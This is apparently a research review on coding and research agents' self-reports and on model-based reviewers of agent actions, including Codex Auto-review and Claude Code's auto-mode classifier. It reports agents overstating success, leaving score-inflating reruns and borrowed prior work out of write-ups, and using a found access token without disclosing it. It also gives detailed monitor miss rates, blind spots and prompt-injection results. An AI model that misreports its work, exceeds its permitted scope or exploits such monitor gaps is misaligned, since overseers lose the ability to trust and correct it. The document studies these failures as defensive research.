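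Most coding agents write a closing message without being asked. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared these messages with the results of tests hidden from the agents. Four agents added features to small web applications in three steps each. Each run had no rules file, a file of coding rules, or a neutral file of similar length. Dhuri called a message an over-claim if the agent reported the task complete while fewer than half of the hidden tests passed.

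| Agent | Steps | Claims that tests pass | Claims of completion | Over-claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 180 | 161 | 18 | 0 |
| Codex CLI | 108 | 106 | 74 | 11 |
| Gemini CLI | 108 | 80 | 52 | 0 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 108 | 93 | 65 | 0 |
| Total | 504 | 440 | 209 | 11 |

Over-claims made up 5% of the completion claims, and all 11 came from Codex CLI when it had the rules file. One rule was to require an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a server recognise a repeated request, wherever a client might retry a request. Another was to implement exactly what the task asked for. Codex CLI required a key even in parts of the application where the task had not mentioned one. The hidden tests never sent a key, so the application rejected their requests. The fault carried over into later steps, and the 11 over-claims came from only four applications.

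Codex CLI's own tests had passed, and in all four applications its first message mentioned the new requirement. Dhuri therefore treats the over-claims as a gap between the report and the task, not as lies. The judge in *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, similarly counts failed hidden tests as an implementation error unless the record shows that the agent knew of a problem and reported otherwise.

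The low number of over-claims is weaker evidence of reliable reporting than it seems. In these tasks, the other three agents always passed at least half of the hidden tests, so they could not over-claim by Dhuri's definition. With the rules file, Codex CLI passed fewer than half in 12 steps and claimed completion in 11 of them, so its completion message was almost useless for identifying the steps that had gone wrong. Dhuri ran each combination of agent, application and file only once and was the only person to score the messages, so the results are a poor guide to how often the same problem would occur with other agents or rules.

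A separate part of the experiment tested whether agents disclosed actions they had no clear permission to take. OpenCode used an access token it had found in a file the task did not require. The token reached the service in nine runs, and in three of them OpenCode did not mention it in its final message. Someone who relied on those messages would not have known there was anything to investigate.

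Unsupported claims are more common in real development work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from recorded sessions with the records of the work and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not fully support it. This standard is much stricter than Dhuri's, because a single unsupported statement is enough to make a report unfaithful, even when the work succeeded.

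The researchers also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated the agent's success. In one session, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent only then discovered that its code discarded every database command, because each block of commands began with a comment. It could have found the fault by running the code and checking for the tables instead of relying on its memory of writing the code.

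### Write-ups of research

Agents sometimes know that a result is inflated but leave this out of their report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and had to invent a training method that beat a strong baseline. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable's method did not improve performance.

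Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from those that scored well by chance. If the scores of a useless method vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will beat the baseline by about 1.2 points on average. In the transcripts, both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them.

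The write-ups also made the methods look more original than they were. The models described their mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged earlier work they had drawn on in their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, already knew of the human method and based its solution on a partial reconstruction of it, but never named the method in the write-up.

Owen and Bye note that the two original write-ups were not directly untrue. The problem was what the models left out, so a reviewer who checked each sentence might have found nothing false. Owen and Bye are unsure how far the behaviour reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence, but the researchers had to check every result themselves.

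Epoch AI asked for a successful invention, and these write-ups were part of presenting it, whereas Ghosh asked for final reports on work that had already passed. An agent may be more candid when nothing further depends on the report, which is also the idea behind rewarding confessions separately. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't establish that the purpose of the reports caused the difference in candor.

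### Using a self-report

The most practical use of self-reports is to decide which runs to review closely. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs contain a violation, that the agent admits 40 of these, and that it wrongly confesses in 19 of the other 950. A reviewer with time for 100 transcripts would find about five violations by choosing at random, but 40 by starting with the 59 confessions. The advantage remains with other numbers as long as the agent confesses much more often after a violation than after a clean run.

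The 941 runs without a confession would still contain ten violations that the agent either did not notice or chose not to report. These may be more serious than the ones it reported. The reviewer should therefore use some of the remaining time to check a random sample of the runs without a confession. Otherwise nobody can estimate how many violations the agent leaves out.

A self-report can also point a reviewer to a specific line or command, which is quicker to check than a whole run. Yang and colleagues' detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, compares each claim in a report with the record of the work, and they do not recommend placing special trust in the agent. The comparison requires a record that the agent could not alter.

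Reporting the deleted branches afterward can't prevent the damage, but it can help someone notice it sooner. If the agent reports that it never checked for unmerged work, the user knows to ask colleagues and inspect the server. If it reports that it did check, the transcript has to contain the command and its output.

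## Review by a different model

A model writes a self-report in the same conversation where it did the work. A developer can instead run the review as a separate process, which can avoid self-attribution bias, or use a different model. Experiments often make both changes at once, so it is hard to tell which one helped.

### A separate process with the same model

In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) changed only the process. Their research agent and the judge that reviewed its work both ran on GPT-5.5. The agent had to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The existing version predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn. Lowering the predictions everywhere makes them more accurate for those regions and can raise the overall score, but it makes them less accurate for boreal forests, which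 do burn.

The researchers argue that something outside the agent must make the final decision, for two reasons. An agent trying to raise a score is badly placed to notice that the score is misleading, and an instruction in its prompt has no effect once the agent has written its report and stopped. Their monitor therefore launches the agent and controls its terminal. When an evaluation has finished and the result files are complete, the monitor sends a summary of the evidence to the judge. Depending on the judge's advice, it then does nothing, sends the agent a correction, or restarts an agent that had reported it was finished. The run ends only when the monitor records it as complete.

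In the clearest run, the agent produced two candidates with overall scores of 0.6774 and 0.6767, a difference within the noise. The higher-scoring candidate lowered the score for a boreal region by 0.086, while the other lowered it by 0.004. The judge rejected the higher-scoring candidate, and the other was accepted. In another run, the monitor rejected a result that looked finished and forced another round of search, which left the original fire model in place.

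Srinivasan and Paragiri present this as a single clean example, so it gives no estimate of how often a monitor changes the outcome. One of their strongest candidates came from a run without the monitor. They also didn't test an agent that applied the full audit to its own work, so some of the benefit may come from the audit's questions rather than from having the monitor answer them. But the monitor can also restart a stopped agent, which no instruction in the agent's prompt can do.

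*VeriHarness* (2026) lists reasons a verifier can catch errors made by the same model. The verifier can compare several attempts at a task and investigate where they disagree, or focus entirely on one claim. It can look up a source or repeat a calculation that the agent skipped. Developers can also give it checks learned from earlier failures. Most of these advantages come from new information, which is also what helped in the self-simulation experiments.

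A separate review step also helped in a system where agents write small programs to detect unsafe actions. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, found security weaknesses in 44.8% of the programs that DeepSeek wrote for one group of tasks. An auditing agent cut this to 8.2%. However, a language model did the counting and may have overlooked the same weaknesses as the auditor.

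### Small agents with a stronger reviewer

*No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared self-audit with review by a stronger model. The comparison used customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's policy and uses tools to change shop orders or flight bookings. The agents ran on six open models, the largest with about 32 billion parameters.

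In the self-audit baseline, the model proposes a message or a tool call. The same model then receives the conversation and the proposal in a second prompt, and approves or corrects the proposal before it takes effect.

NOD, the researchers' own design, divides the work among three roles. A Navigator keeps a written record of the customer's goal, the constraints and any missing information. An Operator talks to the customer and proposes actions. The Navigator and Operator both use the small model. A Director, which runs on GPT-5.1, reviews only critical actions, such as cancelling an order or changing a booking. It can approve an action, send it back for revision or block it.

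The researchers tested partial versions of the design on the four Qwen models, and the table shows the average results. Success is the share of tasks completed, and precision is the share of executed critical actions that were correct.

| Design | Retail success | Retail precision | Airline success | Airline precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 41.2% | 77.4% | 35.2% | 82.0% |
| Self-audit of each proposal | 38.9% | 78.4% | 39.3% | 84.2% |
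| Written record, no reviewer | 50.0% | 78.1% | 39.3% | 82.5% |
| Written record, same small model as reviewer | 48.8% | 78.8% | 39.8% | 88.2% |
| Written record, GPT-5.1 as reviewer | 53.4% | 87.4% | 43.7% | 91.5% |

In retail, the written record raised success more than any reviewer did. Adding the same small model as a reviewer hardly changed success in either domain, although it made the airline agents' actions more precise. Using GPT-5.1 as the reviewer improved both success and precision in both domains.

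Access to a stronger model did not explain the whole gain. In one variant, GPT-5.1 only rewrote the record at the points where a revision could occur, without giving a verdict. The success rate on airline tasks was then 39.2%, no better than without a reviewer. The rate reached 46.5% when GPT-5.1 could tell the agent to revise its plan but could not block actions.

The experiment can't show that a reviewer from a different maker is better, because GPT-5.1 was also much stronger than the agents it reviewed. The largest gain in success, from 38.0% to 61.7% in retail, came with GPT-OSS-20B, which is an OpenAI model like GPT-5.1. When GPT-5.1 filled all three roles, success rose from 60.8% to 69.3% in retail and from 52.0% to 54.0% in airline. Even without NOD, GPT-5.1 completed more retail tasks than the average Qwen agent did with GPT-5.1 supervising it.

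The paper reports the number of turns and reviewer calls, but not what they cost in money. Across the six models, the Director reviewed about 27% of the agent's turns in retail and 18% in airline. Compared with the agent alone, conversations had 13% more turns in retail and 24% more in airline. The Navigator also rewrites its whole record at every turn, so the model has to produce more text.

With Qwen3-14B as the agent, replacing the Director's most lenient instructions with its strictest raised precision on retail tasks from 83.4% to 87.7% but lowered success from 50.9% to 45.3%. Of the retail runs in which the Director blocked an action, 94% already contained an incorrect critical action, which suggests that it had approved an earlier mistake.

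Limiting review to critical actions keeps costs down, but it leaves the rest of the conversation unchecked. In one retail task, a customer wanted to exchange earbuds for a cheaper pair. The agent working alone invented a credit card number, and the exchange failed. Under NOD, the exchange went through with a refund to the customer's gift card. But the agent had first told the customer repeatedly that a card with a $17.00 balance could not take a $26.48 refund, even though a refund adds to the balance.

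### An auditor that cannot change the records

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of agents that trade on financial markets, proposes an audit agent that runs on a different model family from the trading agent, because an auditor built on the same model may share the trading agent's blind spots. The auditor would have read-only access, so it couldn't alter the trading agent or damage the evidence in its records.

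Ordinary software, not a language model, would keep the records, rerun decisions on the same inputs and compare the agent's books with the broker's. The audit agent would then reconstruct what happened and draft findings, citing the records that support each one. A person would check the cited records, not just the summary, before signing off.

The researchers illustrate this with an invented case in which an altered headline leads a trading agent to buy NVIDIA shares. The agent's books show 3,000 shares, while the broker's statement shows 2,800. Simple software can find that mismatch, but the audit agent has the harder task of tracing the false headline to every order that relied on it.

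Read-only access protects the records even when the auditor makes mistakes. Using a different model family for the auditor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the trading agent's model.

Nobody has tested the proposal yet, but Ren and colleagues suggest doing so by planting known faults in a simulated trading history and counting how many of the affected decisions the audit agent finds. Some results in their survey show what could go wrong. In one study, leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time, so a rerun with a different result doesn't prove that a record is false. In another, language models that monitored a simulated market relied on names that revealed each trader's role. When the researchers removed the names, the monitors' detection scores fell by 8 to 18 points, and a simple trained detector did better.

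### When two reviewers miss the same action

Suppose two reviewers see every proposed action and either can block it. A bad action gets through only if both miss it. Let m1 and m2 be their miss rates, and let r be the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, a miss by one reviewer doesn't change the chance that the other misses the same action. The probability that both miss is

m1 × m2 + r × √(m1(1 − m1)) × √(m2(1 − m2)).

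The product m1 × m2 is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The rest of the overlap is the covariance of the misses, which equals their correlation times the product of their standard deviations.

Take a miss rate of 17% for the first reviewer, as in Anthropic's first published test, and an invented rate of 10% for the second. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.17 × 0.10 = 1.7% of bad actions. If r is 0.5, they miss

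0.017 + 0.5 × 0.376 × 0.300 = 0.073,

or about 7.3%, more than four times as many. The second reviewer would catch 90% of the first one's misses if their errors were independent, but only 57% if r were 0.5. The joint rate can never exceed 10%, the lower of the two miss rates, so r can't be higher than about 0.74 in this example.

Letting either reviewer block an action also increases false alarms. If each wrongly blocks 0.4% of acceptable actions, together they block up to 0.8%. The total is lower if they tend to block the same acceptable actions, so correlation reduces the false alarms a second reviewer adds as well as its benefit.

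The correlation between two reviewers' errors depends on what they can see as well as on which models they are. If neither can inspect the server, both may approve deleting a branch that holds a colleague's unmerged work, even if different companies made them. The same is true when outside investigators use several models to read transcripts, or add a person's reading to a model's, as when the evaluator METR used GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst.

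### How often models err together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

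The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err, so it can't be used as r. The formula depends on how often both models err on the same question, and a reviewer that can only approve or block has just one way to miss a bad action.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured this correlation for 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table applies the measured correlations to the example with miss rates of 17% and 10%.

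| Questions | Pair of models | Correlation of errors | Bad actions both would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed subjects | Same provider | 0.53 | 7.7% |
| Mixed subjects | Different providers | 0.46 | 6.9% |
| Harder set | Same provider | 0.40 | 6.2% |
| Harder set | Different providers | 0.38 | 6.0% |

Changing the provider would therefore lower the rate of joint misses by less than one percentage point. Answering exam questions is only a rough stand-in for judging an agent's actions, but on this evidence it would be far too optimistic to assume that the models' errors are independent.

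Adding more models helps less than pairwise correlations suggest. All 15 models were wrong on 3.3% of the mixed questions, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those questions. In a larger test, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about 2.5 times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested the effect of model families more directly. They had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and used simple classifiers to read the judgements from the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, the correlation of errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another type, the correlation was also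 lower across families, but the share was higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4% within families). The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

Results for named models also vary with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the paper gives a usual range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, and an average of 0.90 among a group of other models. That study measured how far answers deviated from a standard, not whether a reviewer missed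 an error. A developer therefore can't use one value of r for two companies' models in every kind of review.

There is better evidence against having a model check its own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models check answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had written each answer. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were.

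The bias extends to other models that make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more two models' mistakes overlap than their accuracy alone would produce. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Mistakes also became more alike as models became more capable.

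### A weaker reviewer from another maker

If the most capable models make the most similar mistakes, a weaker second reviewer may be more independent of the first, but it also misses more on its own. In the example, the strong second reviewer misses 10% of bad actions, and with r at 0.5 the pair misses 7.3%. If a weaker model from another maker misses 30%, and its errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the first reviewer's, the pair misses 8.5%. The weaker model would be the better choice only if its correlation with the first reviewer were below about 0.13.

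Song's review experiment gives some support to this argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another maker, scored 24.0% when it reviewed Claude's work with the original request and 27.0% without it, while a new Claude session scored 28.6%. These differences were not statistically significant, but the outside reviewer showed no overall advantage.

One review by Claude and one by the stronger GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. The mixed pair missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent, which implies a correlation (r) of roughly 0.31 between their misses. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so much of its advantage over two Claude reviews may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model.

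The type of work mattered too. On code, a new session of Claude scored higher than any reviewer from another maker. On technical tutorials, every outside reviewer, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored higher than every form of review by Claude. So a weaker model can be a useful reviewer where the model that wrote the work has a particular weakness.

A different model also raises false alarms of its own. Song attributed 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms to the reviewers' own training. In most of these, the reviewer flagged a tool or feature in the text as nonexistent. An older model could likewise block a harmless command because the command is newer than the model's training data.

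Developers can compare candidate reviewers by running each one alongside the existing reviewer on the same bad actions and counting the actions that both miss. This requires a large set of bad actions. Anthropic's first test had 52, so a joint miss rate of 7.3% would mean about four actions and a rate of 1.7% about one, too few to tell the two rates apart with confidence.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no labelled examples. They put a claim and its opposite to each model separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and if two models do so, they share an error. A developer could ask each reviewer, in separate prompts, whether the user authorised deleting the 14 branches and whether the user did not authorise it. The check can't detect reviewers that answer consistently but wrongly. If both reviewers say the user authorised the deletion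 and reject the opposite claim, the check finds no contradiction, whether or not the user meant the branches on the server.

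## Reviewers built into coding agents

Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex in April. In both, when an action needs approval, a model reviews it instead of the user. The protection this gives depends on which actions reach the reviewer and how it decides whether the user authorised them.

### How Codex Auto-review works

Codex runs most actions inside its sandbox without review. In manual mode, the agent waits for the user to answer each request for approval. Auto-review sends these requests to a second Codex agent instead and leaves the sandbox's limits unchanged. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the requests include shell commands that have to run outside the sandbox, network connections that the sandbox blocks, edits to files outside the permitted folders, visits to new websites and some calls to tools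 that the user has connected.

In the branch example, the command that deletes 14 branches on the server needs the network, so the reviewer would see it. If the agent instead overwrote a half-finished file in the project folder, nobody would review the edit, because the sandbox allows it.

The reviewer reads a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact request. It does not see the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts without changing anything, but rarely does. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI wants the reviewer to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm, such as leaked secrets, deleted data or weakened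 security settings. It may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex gives the agent the reasons and instructs it not to seek the same result through a workaround. The agent may continue only if it finds a materially safer way. Otherwise it must stop and ask the user. Codex ends the turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews, which limits an agent's chances to try variations until one passes. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

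### What OpenAI's figures measure

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused; the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Refused; the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

In manual mode, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have interrupted someone. With Auto-review, three did, which fits OpenAI's estimate that sessions stop for approval about 200 times less often. These figures don't show how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous, or whether the seven refused ones were.

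OpenAI's closest measure to a false alarm rate has a similar problem. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved by hand in March 2026. The other 0.9% are false alarms only if users were right to approve them, and Trębacz and colleagues themselves argue that tired or inexperienced users approve commands they don't understand.

Ordinary traffic contains few dangerous actions, so OpenAI measured recall on prepared test sets:

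| Test set | Contents | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | Synthetic cases of unintended data transfer, weakened security and irreversible operations | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injection | Synthetic attacks that try to run code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | Whole runs from an existing benchmark for monitors | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The 99.3% covers only some kinds of attack. When OpenAI added attacks that delete or tamper with data, recall fell to 90.2%. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer let most of the additional cases through because it rated them as not serious enough, and the researchers often agreed. So part of that miss rate reflects disagreement about which actions should be refused.

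MonitoringBench uses a more lenient score, because a run counts as caught if the reviewer would refuse any action in it. By this measure, a reviewer that refused 1% of actions at random would catch 18% of runs with 20 reviewed actions.

OpenAI does not present Auto-review as a guarantee of security. Its testers found that the reviewer sometimes approved commands it should have stopped, and OpenAI does not expect this class of system to become fully reliable. It also warns that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where its actions are not reviewed. OpenAI recommends other safeguards against scheming, including monitoring the model's chain of thought.

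### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode decides what to review without relying on a sandbox. The agent can read and search files without a check, and it can edit files inside the project folder because users can inspect those edits through version control. Almost everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits elsewhere on the machine, goes to a reviewing model that Anthropic calls the classifier. Many users have written rules that approve whole categories of commands in advance. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

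The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. An action that passes runs immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model receives the same input with a different final instruction and reasons about it before deciding. Because the rest of the input is unchanged, the software can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

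The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Leaving out the tools' outputs keeps it from reading planted instructions, which attackers usually put in files or web pages that the agent reads. A separate scanner checks these outputs before they reach the agent and adds a warning if they look like an attack. Anthropic also tried a version that read only the tool calls. It missed the fewest bad actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

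OpenAI, by contrast, shows its reviewer both the agent's visible messages and the tool outputs. If an earlier listing named a colleague as a branch's owner, Codex's reviewer could see that, while Claude Code's could not. But Codex's reviewer also reads text that an attacker may have written. Anthropic has since given Claude Code's classifier some selected facts, such as the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved changes.

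The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. A request to "clean up my branches" therefore does not authorise a mass deletion. When an agent delegates work to a second agent, the second agent receives the task as a user message, so everything in it would look authorised. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier when the first agent hands over the task and again when the results come back.

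After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the process if no user is present. By November 2026, the classifier normally ran on Claude Sonnet 5, and interactive sessions started in auto mode by default on every plan, although some other ways of running Claude Code had different defaults. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

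### The first test of auto mode

In Anthropic's first test, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised. On other cases in the test, it had a 0.4% false alarm rate and a 17% miss rate.

The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a miss rate p measured on n actions:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 9.4% to 29.7% for the 52 real actions, nine of which were missed, and from 4.4% to 7.3% for the 1,000 synthetic leaks. The estimate for real mistakes is therefore much less precise and could be off by a factor of almost two in either direction. OpenAI's 9.7% for overeagerness falls inside Anthropic's interval for real mistakes, so the two figures would not show that Codex's reviewer is better even if the companies had used similar cases.

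The 52 overeager actions may also be easier to catch than average, because they include only mistakes that someone noticed. A classifier could also tend to overlook the ones people missed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated the user's words as permitting more than they did. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

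### Who has tested auto mode

Anthropic later hired a research vendor to compare the classifier with human testers. It also ran a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, and commissioned another firm, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. Two academic groups published their own tests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous requests. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same requests in November with newer software.

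| Who ran the test | Bad actions | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic with a research vendor | 1,053 plainly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research with Anthropic | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding runs | 12%, then 7% after changes |
| Trajectory Labs for Anthropic | 720 attempts at prompt injection | 0% |
| Ji and colleagues | 142 actions beyond the permitted scope | 81% |
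| Yang and colleagues | 24 actions beyond the permitted scope | 54% |

All the low rates come from tests that Anthropic ran, paid for or took part in. But the tests also differ in the kinds of bad action they cover, so this pattern alone doesn't show that Anthropic's involvement lowered the rates.

In the vendor's study, testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured. Their attention declined as a session went on, and they refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

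Such a user also adds little to the classifier in Anthropic's results. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If they had reviewed every command alongside the classifier, the miss rate would have fallen from 11.0% to 10.4%. Someone protecting their own code might do better, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so people who did riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The comparison also leaves out harm that the safety systems missed.

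At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4% per call, false alarms alone would produce a block in 10% of sessions if each had about 26 calls.

### The tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic the attacks that the classifier missed, along with recommendations. Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested both versions on a second set of attacks. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one caught. Anthropic had never seen the second set, so the improvement probably extends beyond the examples it had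 studied.

Anthropic published the miss rates of 12% and 7%. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the methods but does not give the rates. It lists questions that developers of such monitors still face, including what it means for a user to authorise an action and how much information the monitor should be given. Apollo is independent of the team that built auto mode, but it sells a monitoring product for agents and hopes to run regular tests for AI companies, which gives it a commercial interest in good relations with Anthropic.

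Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex Auto-review. With the permission checks off, the average success rate against the Claude models was 0.09%. Because these models resisted almost every attack on their own, the result is weak evidence of how well auto mode's classifier stops attacks.

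The results are more informative about Codex. With full access and no reviewer, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. Auto-review and the sandbox together cut that rate by about 70%. OpenAI had reported a miss rate of 0.7% for prompt injection, but it used its own collection of attacks and counted only actions that reached the reviewer. In the new test, some harmful actions may never have triggered a review. Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser tools, so the test left out safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

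### Why the independent tests found far more misses

Ji and colleagues built a benchmark of 128 requests called AmPermBench. The agent had to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files in a simulated environment. Some requests named the exact target. Others mentioned only a range of ticket numbers, and the broadest dropped the word "my", so they did not state whose jobs the agent could cancel. For each request, a fixed list defined what the agent was allowed to change. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 changes:

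| Actions | Beyond scope | Missed | Within scope | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The classifier blocked 30% of the out-of-scope actions it reviewed and 32% of the permitted ones, so it did not distinguish between them on these requests. Auto mode raised the share of tasks that ended both safely and successfully from 29.7% to 32.8%.

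The classifier's limited scope explains part of the gap between the 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17%. In this benchmark, the simulated lists of jobs and stored objects were files in the project folder, so the agent could remove someone else's object by editing a file that Claude Code doesn't check. A real job queue is rarely a file in the user's project. Ji and colleagues argue that the missing check still matters where project files control live systems, such as when a company defines its servers in code. Even without the file edits, the miss rate was 70.3%.

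The choice of cases explains more of the difference in miss rates. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side in their benchmark. They describe it as a stress test and caution that its miss rate does not contradict the one Anthropic measured on real mistakes.

The greatest difficulty is defining authorisation. Ji and colleagues believe their labels mechanically apply each request's limits. Yang and colleagues examined this when they ran the benchmark on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions the three agents proposed, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor earlier tool outputs. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose files, but the benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own.

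The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated the permitted environment and, depending on the task, the owner and the part of the software. They submitted the same recorded actions to each product's reviewer again:

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
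| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, so the table is not a ranking of the products. Claude Code's agent proposed 24 out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's proposed 35, and Codex's proposed 84.

Unclear requests don't fully justify the reviewers' decisions. Under Anthropic's own rule, the classifier should have blocked actions on targets that the agent had chosen without the user's approval. But a reviewer that applied the rule consistently would also have blocked many permitted actions, because nothing in the request distinguished them from the others. Asking the user is better in such cases, as Yang and colleagues recommend, although they did not measure how often an agent would have to ask.

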